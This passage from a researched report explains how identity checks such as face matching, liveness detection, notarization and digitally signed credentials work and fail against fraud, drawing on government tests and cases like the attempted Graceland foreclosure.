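False match rate = pairs of different people accepted as the same ÷ all pairs of different people compared

False non-match rate = pairs of the same person rejected as different ÷ all pairs of the same person compared

The Department of Homeland Security, which ran the document tests described earlier, also tested face-matching software from 16 companies. It used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met all of the department's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Three systems rejected more than half of genuine pairs. Paravision reported the lowest false match rate, about one in 300,000, based on 26 errors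 in nearly 8 million comparisons.

A thief can improve on those odds by choosing a license whose holder looks similar. On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common when the impostor and the holder were demographically similar, and only seven of the 16 systems had acceptable rates for such pairs. If a system wrongly matched one random pair in 10,000, an 11-fold increase would raise the rate to about one in 900. A thief with 100 suitable stolen licenses would then have roughly a 10% chance of at least one match, if the attempts were independent.

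Face matching stops most strangers from using a genuine ID that isn't theirs, but it does nothing against a forged one. If a forger puts their own photo beside a real doctor's name, the selfie will match because both pictures show the forger. More accurate software would only report the match with more confidence. A match is therefore only as reliable as the document check before it.

### When one genuine document fits two people

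Sometimes a real document carries a morph, a picture that software has blended from photos of different people. NIST warns that a morph can cause face recognition systems to match it to each of them. The vector for a morph of two people lies between their own vectors, close enough to both to pass the threshold.

CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* describes how someone can submit a morph with a passport application and later let another person use the passport. A licensed nurse could do this for an unlicensed friend. Checking the passport for forgery would reveal nothing, because its security features and the record behind it would be genuine. The fraud requires the real holder's cooperation, which most identity thieves don't have, and none of the impostors described earlier is known to have used this method. Ordinary graphics software can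 produce morphs, but smartphone apps and AI tools have made it easier.

Some morph detectors examine only the submitted photo, while others compare it with a second picture of the applicant from a trusted source, such as a camera at a border. A leading detector of the second kind would catch about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photo in 100, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. If ten of 100,000 passport applications contained morphs, it would catch about seven and flag roughly 1,000 honest applicants.

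Mei Ngan of NIST suggests running morph detectors in the background and investigating flagged cases afterward. Detectors that work from a single photo still struggle with new types of morph. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's continuing comparison of detectors, uses a limit of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photos.

An issuer can prevent most morphing by taking applicants' photos on site, because applicants then can't alter them. American motor vehicle departments generally do this, while passport offices often accept pictures applicants bring. Fordham University's *NIST releases article to combat face morph detection* recommends that employers take ID photos this way too. A hospital that prints a staff badge from an emailed picture loses this protection.

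### Testing for a live person

An impostor with a stolen ID may try to pass the selfie comparison by holding a photo of the real holder up to the camera. Liveness checks look for this kind of presentation attack. A passive check analyzes an ordinary picture or video for signs of paper, a screen or a mask. An active check makes the user do something, such as blink or turn their head. As with documents, APCER is the share of attacks accepted, and BPCER is the share of genuine users rejected.

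Homeland Security tested 12 passive and six active liveness detection systems, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of the active systems accepted few enough attacks to meet the department's minimum standard, but only one passive system, Paravision's, did.

| System | Type | APCER | BPCER | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
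| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Unnamed system, PAD-A 2 | Active | 0% | About 6% | Not reported |

PAD-A 2 stopped every attack in the test but rejected about one genuine user in 17. Paravision's system rejected far fewer genuine users but let through about one attack in 59. The times are not directly comparable because the passive figure covers only the software, while the active figure includes the user's actions.

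Lighting can matter as much as the choice of product. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies from 634 volunteers. The vendors had set them to reject about 1% of genuine users. On average, the systems rejected 4% in office lighting, 8% when an app took the selfie without staff guidance, and 14% in low light. On one phone, a system that rejected nobody in office lighting rejected 66% of people in low light. Only one system kept its rejection rate below 3% on every phone and in every setting. Howard and colleagues measured only wrongful rejections, so their results don't show how many attacks these systems would have accepted.

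Injection attacks need different defenses because the false video is never shown to a camera. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out that the international standard behind APCER and BPCER does not cover injection attacks. A company can therefore truthfully advertise an excellent score for presentation attacks while its app accepts injected video.

One defense is to look for the software that supplies the false video. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a system that does this without using what the picture shows, as an added layer to a liveness check. Another defense uses the phone's motion sensors, because raising a phone to take a selfie moves it in ways that an injected video may not reproduce. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes this as extra evidence, and notes that two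 European specifications, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461, also emphasize detecting injection. But an attacker with full control of the phone might also falsify its sensor readings. Researchers have already used an altered Android phone to replace an identity app's live camera feed.

### Face swaps on a live call

In a live face swap, the attacker sits in front of a webcam while software replaces their face with someone else's in each frame. A virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera, feeds the result into the call. Firc and colleagues say some tools need only one public photo of the target and a consumer graphics card. They cite a widely reported case in which an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

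A swapped face copies the attacker's movements, so a client who asks the caller to turn their head or smile will rule out only a recording. Firc and colleagues tested whether such requests make a swap easier for software to detect. Six volunteers took part in 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, which used two public tools, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then performed random actions such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face with a hand.

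The complete system accepted two of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). To see how much the movements helped, Firc and colleagues compared a single detector's scores while people sat still and while they moved. They calculated the chance that the detector would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 with the scores averaged over all the movements.

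Turning the head seemed to make deepfakes easier to detect, although the sample was too small to be sure. Smiling and other expressions made no clear difference. Covering part of the face made FaceFusion harder to detect than sitting still, with a score of 0.840 compared with 0.910. This may be because the researchers had turned on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, but they did not repeat the test with it off. Passing a hand in front of the face, a popular home test for deepfakes, is unreliable against tools with a feature like this.

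Each action also took longer in attack sessions, with medians of 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 in genuine sessions. Software can measure differences this small, but a client on an ordinary call can't distinguish them from a slow connection. The study included only six people from one broad ethnic group and left out sessions that timed out, so its error rates may not hold elsewhere. It also tested only software, and a client watching the same calls without a detector might have missed far more attacks.

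Even a perfect liveness check shows only that a live person is on camera. The people who allegedly staged court hearings for CM Bufete's clients appeared live on camera, so they would have passed without a face swap. The relying party still needs a trustworthy picture of the professional to compare with the face on the screen, and the register could supply one.

### What a photo on the register would add

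A register photo would help most when the relying party meets the professional in person. Leticia Gallarzo, the impostor nurse described earlier, could not have changed a photo held by Michigan's nursing board. An employer comparing her with the board's photo of the real nurse would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The employer could also use the best matching software, which now outperforms typical people at such comparisons, according to Gray and colleagues.

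As the Kenyan case showed, this works only if the issuer controls the photo. The issuer should take the photo in person or compare it with an ID that the issuer has properly checked, and require the same evidence before changing it. A photo would not expose a wrongly issued license, because it would show the person who obtained the license.

A mismatch is useful online too. If the face on a video call clearly differs from the register photo, even allowing for an old picture, the client should stop and contact the professional through the register. A match means much less because the photo is public. An impostor can give it to a face-swap tool, and the client would then be comparing the register photo with a copy of it.

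Two further experiments by Kramer and colleagues are the closest available test of how well people would detect such a copy. The researchers had ChatGPT create new pictures of celebrities and showed them, mixed with real photos, to 115 people, who were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 127 people saw each picture between two photos of the same celebrity that were labeled as real, and they were right 58% of the time. The reference photos raised the estimated chance of recognizing a generated picture as generated from 32% to 56%, but lowered the chance of recognizing a real one as real from 70% to 62%.

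Clients usually know a lawyer's face less well than a film star's. For celebrities whom participants barely recognized, the model's estimate of accuracy with reference photos was 55% for both real and generated pictures, with uncertainty wide enough to include guessing. At those rates, a client would judge 55% of real pictures and 45% of generated ones to be real, so a judgment of "real" would multiply the odds that a picture is real by only about 1.2 (55/45). The experiment used still pictures. Moving video might give the client more clues, or poor image quality might hide some.

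Keeping the register photo private would not solve this problem, because an impostor can often find another picture of the same person on an employer's website or social media. An issuer could still share the photo only with hospitals and other employers, who can compare it with the professional in person. A client who has seen a lawyer only on a screen would learn more by calling the phone number on the register.

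## Notarization in person and by video

When an owner sells land, the buyer, the lender and the county office that records the deed may never meet the person who signed it. They rely on a notary, who checks the signer's ID and face and certifies the result in writing. But an impostor can also fake the notary's own credential, a commission from the state, so anyone who relies on a notarized deed is trusting both the signer's identity and the notary's.

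### What the notary certifies

American notaries are impartial witnesses. They verify that a document's signers are who they claim to be and are signing voluntarily, according to *Protecting Tennesseans from Real Estate Fraud*, a study by TACIR, a commission that advises Tennessee's legislature. For a deed, the notary usually takes an acknowledgment, in which the signer confirms that they signed willingly. In Tennessee, the notary then certifies that the signer "personally appeared" and gave satisfactory evidence of identity.

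The certificate is not evidence that the document's contents are true. A notary doesn't check that the signer owns the land, and a correctly notarized loan agreement can describe a loan that nobody made. A title company checks ownership by searching the land records, and it often handles the closing, when the sale becomes final.

In France, Germany, Spain and most of Latin America, notaries do much more than American notaries. These civil-law notaries are trained lawyers who usually draft the deed, check that the seller has the right to sell, explain the consequences to both sides and keep the original. An immigrant who knows that system may expect the same from an American notary, and some fraudsters exploit the confusion by advertising themselves as "notarios".

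Becoming a notary in the United States takes far less preparation. TACIR found that thirty states require training, an exam or both, but none requires more than six hours of instruction. Virginia requires neither. An applicant there pays a $45 fee, takes an oath and buys a seal, according to *Deed Fraud Study Final Report* (Jones, Raymond and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's legislature. Virginia also requires no training to notarize by video.

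### Signing in the notary's presence

The notary begins by identifying the signer. Tennessee accepts a government ID, the notary's acquaintance with the signer, or the sworn statement of a witness who knows the signer. California no longer lets notaries rely on acquaintance alone. The notary can examine the physical ID and compare its photo with the person in front of them. The signer then signs in ink, and the notary signs and stamps the certificate.

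Some notaries also record the act in a journal. In California, the entry must include the ID's serial number and expiration date. For deeds and powers of attorney, it must also include the signer's right thumbprint. Nobody compares the thumbprint with anything at the time, but it may deter an impostor and can help investigators later. Tennessee requires a journal entry only when the notary charges a fee, and doesn't specify what it must contain. Virginia requires no journal for in-person work.

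The seal is usually an ink stamp with the notary's name and title. Tennessee's Secretary of State prescribes the design, but private retailers sell the stamps. State law doesn't require buyers to prove they hold a commission, though retailers often ask for proof. Many counties also publish recorded deeds online, with real notaries' stamps and signatures that a forger can copy.

### Signing by video

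Remote online notarization replaces the meeting with a recorded video call. By mid-2024, 47 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws allowing some form of it, according to the National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised*. If the notary doesn't already know the signer, the process usually works like this:

1. The signer photographs the front and back of a driver's license or passport, and an outside company's software analyzes the pictures.
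2. The signer answers multiple-choice questions drawn from credit files and other personal records, such as which of five addresses they have never lived at.
3. The signer and notary talk over live video, and the signer signs electronically.
4. The notary adds an electronic seal and a digital certificate, which lets software check who notarized the file and whether anyone has changed it since.
5. The service stores the recording. Tennessee requires online notaries to keep their records for at least five years.

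Rules vary by state. Virginia lets online notaries verify identity by combining two methods from a list that includes an ID, personal questions and an earlier in-person identity check by a bank, employer or law firm. An impostor who fooled the bank would already satisfy one of the two methods.

Most states require the signer to answer four of five personal questions correctly within two minutes. If each question has five options, someone who guesses every answer has about a one in 150 chance of passing (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵). But someone who knows three answers and guesses the other two will pass 36% of the time, and someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right will pass 92% of the time.

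The questions therefore stop strangers, but not those who have bought the victim's data. Jones and colleagues point out that thieves have repeatedly stolen and sold the kind of credit and address records that the questions draw on. They also cite an article on the website of Alloy, a company that sells identity checks, in which the writer found the answers to his own questions through Google. A spouse or sibling may already know the answers and could supply them to an impostor from off camera.

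Relying on a notary's personal acquaintance with the signer is also riskier on video than in person, where a notary who has known the signer for years is hard to fool. Many states waive the ID analysis and the questions for someone the notary knows, so an impostor who convincingly imitates the signer's face and voice on a call might avoid both.

### What the county recorder checks

After the signing, someone files the deed with a county official, whose title may be recorder, register of deeds or clerk of court. In Tennessee, the register checks that the document is legible, is a type the law allows to be recorded, and has a complete notarial certificate. If it passes, the register must record it. Under state guidance, registers should not judge whether a document is legally sufficient, and they don't have to ask the person filing it for ID.

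Virginia's clerks must record a document that appears complete even if they think it is forged. In many parts of the state, they don't check the notary's commission number against the state's database. Since 2025, Texas has required photo ID from anyone filing a deed in person, but the person filing the deed may not be the person who signed it.

In October 2014, a man recorded a quitclaim deed transferring a property to his company, according to a court order from Davidson County, Tennessee (Tennessee Courts, 2021). A quitclaim deed transfers whatever interest the signer has in a property, without promising that the signer has any. No one had shown that the woman who signed this deed had an interest in the property, and the notary named on it later testified that she had not notarized it.

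The deed was recorded anyway. Six months later the company obtained a court order confirming its title, and in June 2015 a buyer with no part in the dispute acquired the property. A genuine notarization would not have fixed the first problem, because it would only have confirmed the woman's identity.

### Four ways a notarization can fail

A false deed can carry a complete notarial certificate for four reasons. For each, the table shows whether a relying party could discover the problem by contacting the notary or the real owner, using contact details found independently.

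| What happened | Calling the notary | Contacting the owner |
|---|---|---|
| No notary took part, and someone forged the seal | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| An impostor deceived a real notary | Doesn't help, because the notary believes the signer was genuine | Exposes it |
| The notary knowingly took part | Doesn't help, because the notary can lie | Exposes it |
| Someone used a notary's stolen seal or online account | Exposes it | Exposes it |

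In 2024, the American Land Title Association (ALTA), the title industry's trade body, surveyed title insurance companies about attempts to impersonate sellers. TACIR reports that the most common scheme used fake notary credentials. The second most common used real credentials without the notary's consent, and the third used fake IDs at in-person notarizations. In the first two schemes, the real notary never meets the signer, so training notaries to spot fake IDs would not stop them.

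Some forged notarizations also look like failures of remote notarization. An ALTA advisory describes a scammer who poses as a seller, refuses to sign in person and asks for a remote notary. The scammer then poses as the notary too and returns falsified documents to the title company. The title company may believe that a remote notarization took place, but no genuine notary, identity check or recording was involved.

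A phone call can expose a forged notary signature. Brian Maughan, an executive at the title insurer Fidelity National Financial, told Inman (2026) about a recorded deed that had changed a vacant property's ownership without a sale. His company's staff knew the notary named on the deed and called her, and she said the signature wasn't hers.

When an impostor deceives a notary, the notary's records may still help investigators. An in-person journal might contain an ID number or thumbprint, and a remote session leaves a video. These records can also expose a complicit notary if the journal has no entry for the signing or the video shows the wrong person.

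Jones and colleagues warn that fraudsters sometimes pay notaries to cooperate. A notary can also certify something false without being bribed. For example, a coworker might ask a notary to stamp a deed that a sick relative supposedly signed at home. According to a 2015 article that Jones and colleagues cite, two-thirds of notary misconduct cases in Colorado involved notarizing a document without the signer present. A notary who agrees to do this may not know about the fraud, but has still removed the only check on the signer.

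A thief can use a notary's stolen credentials for as long as other people accept them. Virginia has no procedure for canceling a stolen commission number, and members of the study's advisory group described stolen credentials that the state still listed as active. Washington State gives notaries ten days to report a lost or stolen stamp and requires the replacement to look different from the old one. A thief who gets into an online notary's account is harder to detect, because the digital certificate will be valid.

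### Graceland

The attempt to take Graceland, Elvis Presley's former home in Memphis, relied on a forged notarization. Presley's daughter, Lisa Marie, died in January 2023. Later that year, a company calling itself Naussany Investments & Private Lending claimed she had borrowed $3.8 million in 2018 and never repaid it. It produced a promissory note and a deed of trust, a document that pledges property as security for a loan. Both supposedly carried the signatures of Lisa Marie and a Florida notary.

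A Memphis newspaper then published a notice that Graceland would be auctioned on May 23, 2024. Lisa Marie Presley's daughter, Riley Keough, sued to stop the sale. Her lawyers had a sworn statement from Kimberly Philbrick, the notary named on the documents, who said she had never met Lisa Marie Presley or notarized anything for her. Fortune (2024) reported that the judge said this put "the authenticity of the signature" in question. He blocked the auction the day before it was due.

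The wording of the certificate also exposed the forgery. It listed both "physical presence" and "online notarization" as options, but Florida did not authorize online notarization until 2020, two years after the document's date (National Notary Association, 2024). Keough's lawyers also told the court that nobody had recorded the deed of trust with the county. A real lender would have had good reason to record it, since recording warns later buyers and lenders about the debt.

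Neither the loan nor the company was real. The Justice Department's indictment accused Lisa Findley of using aliases to make the company look genuine, and of using real people's names, signatures and notary seals without authority. In her plea agreement, Findley accepted the government's account as true, according to Good Morning America. She pleaded guilty to mail fraud in February 2025 and was sentenced to 57 months, according to *Missouri Woman Sentenced in Scheme to Fraudulently Foreclose on Graceland* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Tennessee).

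Jones and colleagues cite Graceland as an example of how AI has made forgery easier, and blame "offshore scammers". But Findley lived in Missouri, and prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced her sentence, so the claim that AI was used is an assumption.

Stricter ID checks by notaries could not have prevented this fraud, because no notary took part. Asking Philbrick exposed it, and anyone who received the documents could have asked her months earlier. Nobody filed the deed of trust, so the county had no chance to examine it. Keough also had advantages that most owners lack, including lawyers who could reach a judge in time and a property famous enough for its auction to attract attention.

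### A video call in Hallandale Beach

Seller impersonators usually target much less famous property. Vacant land suits them best, because nobody lives there to notice a "for sale" sign. In 2024 someone offered a vacant lot in Hallandale Beach, Florida, to a local real estate broker. The supposed owner said she was deaf and asked to communicate by text, according to a report by Heather Walker of the TV station WSVN. The broker asked for two forms of ID, and both matched the property records.

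The broker listed the lot for $60,000, and his son, Udi Levi, offered $52,000 in cash. Lauren Albrecht, whose company, Florida Title and Trust, was handling the closing, noticed that the seller had a West Virginia driver's license but that tax bills for the lot had gone to the Bahamas since 1978. She asked for what she calls "proof of life", and the seller's side objected that the woman was hard of hearing. A few days later, an email said the woman was ready for a video call.

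The woman on the Zoom call resembled the photos on the IDs. She looked at the camera and did not react when asked to raise her hand. Albrecht concluded that the call showed "a video playing on a loop", according to NBC6's *‘It is not real’*. A reverse image search matched the ID photo to a California woman who had been missing since 2018. The lot's real owner was dead, and her niece, who had been paying the taxes, was not selling it.

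*‘It shocked me’* (Matter, 2024) reports that the scammer used AI to turn the missing woman's photo into a video. Two police agencies also described the case to Walker as AI fraud. This is plausible because a scammer with only a photo would have needed a way to animate it. But none of these reports mentions a forensic examination of the video, so AI use remains an allegation.

This was a title company's own identity check, and the scammer never reached a notary, so Jones and colleagues are wrong to call it a remote notarization. The case shows that someone can use a fake video to appear on a closing agent's screen, but not that a fake video can pass the ID analysis and personal questions of a remote notarization.

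Asking the woman to raise her hand worked only because the video was a recording and not a live face swap. The tax address was a better clue because it came from the county's records and would have been just as suspicious if the video had been flawless. A deaf seller might not respond to a spoken request, so Albrecht also had to overcome that excuse. Typing the request into the chat would have removed it.

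The FBI's *Protect Your Property from Illegal Sales Through Parcel Owner Impersonation* (2026) describes the same type of fraud and advises buyers to send a certified letter to the owner's address in the land tax records. In the Hallandale Beach case, such a letter might well have reached the niece.

Agents can also ask sellers questions that no data broker can answer. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Preventing Seller Impersonation Fraud in Residential and Commercial Transactions* suggests asking what the seller wants to do about an old shed on the land when there is no shed. A seller who goes along with it is probably an impostor. A puzzled seller may be genuine, but could also be an impostor who has looked at a satellite photo.

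### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable national count of forged or fraudulent notarizations. The best available figures come from several organizations that counted different things.

| Who collected it | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ALTA | 28% in 2023, and 19% in April 2024 alone | Title insurance companies that saw at least one attempt to impersonate a seller |
| National Association of Realtors, 2025 | 63% | Surveyed association executives, attorneys and government affairs directors who knew of deed or title fraud in their markets in the past year |
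| CertifID, 2023 | 54% | Real estate professionals who had met an attempt to impersonate a seller in the past six months |
| FBI, 2024 | 9,359 complaints and nearly $174 million in losses | Online real estate fraud, including investment, rental and timeshare schemes |
| Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, 2019 to 2024 | 185 | Dwellings reported stolen to police in Tennessee |

The surveys show that many people in the industry have come across the problem, but not how many sales it affects. A title company that handles thousands of closings counts toward ALTA's 28% after a single attempt, even one it stopped. CertifID sells fraud protection to the real estate business, so it benefits from a high number.

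Complaints in the FBI's category fell from 11,727 in 2022 to 9,359 in 2024, but the drop is weak evidence about forged deeds because the category mostly covers other kinds of fraud. TACIR calculates roughly one stolen dwelling for every 3,000 home sales in Tennessee. That ratio probably understates the problem because it excludes vacant land, which made up 62% of the cases reported in the Realtors' survey, and because an absent owner may not discover a forged deed for years.

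Maughan told Inman that deed fraud affected a very small percentage of about four million residential sales in 2025, but he gave no exact figure. His company sells protection against fraud, which makes his admission that it is rare more credible.

Even less is known about AI's share. In Broward County, which includes Hallandale Beach, the property appraiser's fraud team had worked on 180 cases by September 2024. The appraiser, Marty Kiar, told NBC6 that his office had one case involving AI. Most of the team's work at that point evidently concerned older methods, though investigators may miss well-made fakes and the tools have since improved.

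### Is remote notarization safer?

Companies that provide remote notarization say it is safer than meeting in person. Singer, in *Multiple Lines of Defense*, argues that a good fake license can fool a notary who only looks at it, while a remote signer has to get past software, personal questions and a live notary. The service also tracks the signer's location and may keep a recording of the session for a decade or more. Singer is a sales director at NotaryCam, a remote notarization company owned by the title insurer Stewart, and gives no data comparing fraud rates for the two methods.

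Her argument about layers depends on how independent they are. Each layer adds work for the impostor, but one set of stolen data can weaken several at once. A criminal who buys a complete file on a property owner can use it both to forge a license and to answer the questions. The government tests of commercial software also showed weaknesses in the ID analysis, and a generated face can be made to match the photo on the forged license.

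There is little evidence that deepfakes have defeated remote notaries. In mid-2024 the National Notary Association said it knew of no attempt to use one in an actual remote notarization. Two years later, Maughan described a call on which two supposed sellers presented IDs that had passed automated checks. When one of them stood up, the image distorted, and an employee had them remove their glasses and put their hands in front of their faces until the image broke up again. His account combines several similar transactions rather than documenting a single case, and in it the employee caught the impostors. As noted earlier, the hand test doesn't work against every face-swap tool.

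The critics also have financial interests. Much of the Virginia study's evidence on deepfakes comes from Entrust, a company that sells identity checks. This evidence includes an estimate that deepfakes account for 40% of fraud attempts against video-based biometric checks, but that figure is not for notarizations. The National Notary Association, which sells training and supplies to notaries, argues that technology cannot replace a notary's judgment. It may be right, particularly when a notary has to judge whether someone is signing willingly. A notary in the same room can see who else is there and ask them to leave, while a camera may show only the signer's head.

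The clearest advantage of remote notarization is that its seals are harder to forge. An ink stamp is easy to copy, but copying the image of an electronic seal doesn't reproduce the digital certificate behind it. This protection is lost if the document is printed, as often happens before recording, because paper can't carry the certificate. A forger can then cut the seal's image out of a scan and paste it onto another deed.

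The Virginia advisory group unanimously supported keeping remotely notarized documents in digital form from signing to storage, but its members disagreed about whether clerks should have to check the certificates. The clerks in the group doubted that anyone could train 120 offices to judge technology that keeps changing. Until someone checks certificates before recording, a forger can avoid needing one by submitting a paper deed with an ordinary ink stamp.

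The available fraud figures cannot show which method is safer. A fair comparison would need the number of frauds per 100,000 notarizations of each kind, with forged seals counted separately because no notarization took place in those cases. It would also need to compare similar sales, because absent owners of vacant land are both more likely to sign remotely and the owners criminals most like to impersonate. Remote notarization could therefore have a higher fraud rate even if its checks were better. Recordings could distort the comparison further by making remote frauds easier to prove.

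## How digitally signed credentials work

An online notary's seal is hard to forge because software can check the digital signature behind it. A licensing board can sign a nurse's or lawyer's license in the same way. The license's appearance then matters much less, because whoever relies on it can use software to check the signature, a number that only the board could have calculated.

### A signature small enough to work out by hand

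The board first writes the license as data, such as a name, a license number and an expiry date. A hash function turns this data into a short number called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a completely different digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible digests, and nobody knows a practical way to find two licenses with the same digest.

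The board then signs the digest using a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. In RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, both keys use the same large number, n, and each has its own exponent. Suppose n is 33, the public exponent is 3 and the private exponent is 7. If a license has the digest 4, the board raises 4 to the power of 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33 (written "mod 33"):

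signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16,384 mod 33 = 16

Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent:

16³ mod 33 = 4,096 mod 33 = 4

The result matches the digest, so the license passes. If a forger changes the expiry date and the altered license has the digest 5, the check fails because the old signature still gives 4. The altered license would need the signature 14, because 14³ mod 33 = 5, but the board never calculated that signature.

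This toy key is easy to break. A forger could try all 33 possible signatures, or factor 33 into 3 × 11 and compute the private exponent. The factors give (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and the private exponent is 7 because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real keys are much larger. In a 2048-bit key, a common size, n has 617 digits, and no one can factor it with today's computers if the issuer chose the two factors well.

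### Copied licenses and replayed answers

A digital signature makes changes to a license detectable, but a copy of the file has the same valid signature. Someone who obtained a nurse's signed license could send it to a hospital and pass as the nurse.

To prevent this, the nurse's phone creates its own pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected hardware. The board includes the phone's public key in the license before signing it. When the nurse applies for a job, the hospital's software sends the phone a fresh random number, called a challenge, and the phone signs it.

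Suppose the phone's public key is n = 55 with exponent 3, and its private exponent is 27. If the challenge is 2, the phone answers 2²⁷ mod 55 = 18, and the hospital confirms that 18³ mod 55 = 2. If a thief records that 18 and replays it when the next challenge is 3, it fails because the correct answer is 42. Real challenges are long enough that the same one almost never occurs twice.

### Self-made issuers and revoked licenses

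Anyone can create a pair of keys. The scammers behind "False Witness", who made fake bar cards, could also have created a key pair, claimed it belonged to the bar, and signed any number of licenses with mathematically valid signatures. The relying party's software must therefore take the issuer's public key from a trusted list of issuers, never from the person being checked.

The list should also record what each issuer may certify. A motor vehicle department's signature is good evidence of someone's name and birth date, but no evidence that they are a doctor. Whoever runs the list needs to vet new issuers, because a fake board that gets onto it could sign licenses that every relying party would accept.

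A signature also stays mathematically valid after the board revokes the license. The Houston nurse who kept working after Texas revoked hers could have kept presenting a signed version. A status list solves this by giving each license a position in a string of zeros and ones. The issuer changes a license's zero to a one when it revokes the license, and it signs and publishes the whole string. The relying party downloads the string and checks the position named in the license.

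W3C's version of the list has at least 131,072 positions, which take up only 16 kilobytes before compression. Its length also protects privacy, because a hospital that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which license it is checking. If the hospital asked the board about one nurse instead, the board would learn where she was applying.

A revocation check is only as current as the relying party's copy of the status list. The hospital needs a rule for when its software can't reach the list, because accepting licenses during an outage may let a revoked nurse through, while refusing them also blocks applicants with valid licenses. An issuer can reduce the problem by signing licenses that last only days or weeks and having the phone fetch new ones, so that a revoked license soon expires.

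### Sharing only part of a license

A bartender who checks a driver's license needs to know whether a customer is old enough to drink, but the card also shows the customer's address. If a digital credential had a single signature over all its data, the holder would have to reveal everything, because the relying party needs all the data to recalculate the digest.

Selective disclosure avoids this by hashing each field separately. The issuer adds a salt, a long random number, to each field before hashing it, then signs the list of resulting digests. To prove the customer's age, her phone sends the field "over 21: yes", its salt and the signed list. The bartender's software hashes the field with its salt and confirms that the digest is on the list. The other digests reveal nothing useful about her name or address.

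Without the salts, a computer could work out a birth date from its digest by hashing every possible date. A century contains only about 36,500, so this would take a fraction of a second. A 128-bit salt multiplies the number of possibilities by about 3 × 10³⁸.

A professional license needs to limit what the holder can hide. A doctor who is barred from prescribing opioids should not be able to show "licensed physician" and leave out the restriction. The issuer can prevent this by putting status and restrictions in a part of the license that the holder must always show.

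Two relying parties that receive the same list of salted digests can tell that they dealt with the same person, so salted hashes do not make the holder anonymous. To prevent such matching, issuers can give each phone a batch of licenses with different salts and keys, but this makes little difference to a lawyer who has to give a name and bar number anyway.

### Passports, phones and barcodes

The common credential formats use different combinations of these parts, so a relying party can't tell which attacks a credential stops just from knowing that it is "digitally signed".

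| Format | Holder's key and challenge | Trusted issuers | Revocation | Selective disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-passport chip | Optional | Countries' signing certificates | No public status list for individual passports | Only by group, such as the photo or all the printed details |
| Mobile driver's license (ISO/IEC 18013-5) | Required | List of motor vehicle departments' certificates | Often short validity periods | Yes, with salted hashes |
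| W3C Verifiable Credential | Optional | Relying party chooses a list | Optional status list | Depends on the signature method |
| SD-JWT | Optional | Relying party chooses a list | Optional status list | Yes, with salted hashes |
| Signed barcode on a plastic card | No | List of issuers' keys | Possible if the barcode includes a list position | No |

An e-passport chip stores the printed details and the photo, along with the issuing country's signature over their digests. If a forger replaces the photo on the chip, the passport will fail the signature check, however good the printing is. This is much better than a picture of the passport, because the relying party can compare the applicant's face with a photo that the government has vouched for. A forger could still copy the data and signature to another chip. Some passports prevent the copy from passing as the original by requiring the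 chip to answer a challenge using a private key that never leaves it.

A mobile driver's license can be read in person without the holder handing over the phone. The phone shows a QR code or touches the reader, and the two devices open an encrypted connection. The reader requests specific fields. The phone sends the ones its owner approves, with their salts and the issuer's signed list of digests, and uses its own key to prove that it is part of this session. The license can include a signed photo, which a hospital can compare with the person holding the phone. A companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 18013-7, covers presenting the license to websites.

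W3C's Verifiable Credentials standard gives issuers a common way to describe a claim, such as a degree, along with its issuer, subject and dates. It leaves many protections to the issuer. A university could issue a degree without tying it to a key held by the graduate, and anyone with a copy of the file could then present it. A relying party therefore needs to know which options the issuer used.

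SD-JWT adds selective disclosure to the JSON Web Token, a common way of sending signed data between websites. If the issuer has included the holder's key, the phone can sign the challenge together with the time and the name of the relying party. Issuers can also use SD-JWT to secure a W3C credential, so the two formats can be used together.

#### Why a copied barcode still passes

A forger can fill an unsigned barcode with any details, but a digital signature makes false details detectable. Changing a birth year from 2008 to 1998 invalidates the signature, and a barcode for an invented person has no valid signature because the issuer never signed those details.

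A forger can still copy a real holder's barcode unchanged. Suppose a forger has a picture of Jane Smith's license and prints her details and barcode on a new card next to their own photo. The signature is valid because the barcode contains exactly what the issuer signed, and the printed text matches the barcode.

The barcode on American licenses holds only about a kilobyte, too little for an ordinary photo, so the signature usually does not cover the holder's photo. A printed barcode also cannot hold a private key or answer a challenge. The signature proves that the issuer licensed someone named Jane Smith with the listed birth date, but not that this is the card it gave her. To confirm that the person with the card is Smith, the relying party still needs a photo from the issuer, or a chip or phone that can answer a challenge.

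### How large a key has to be

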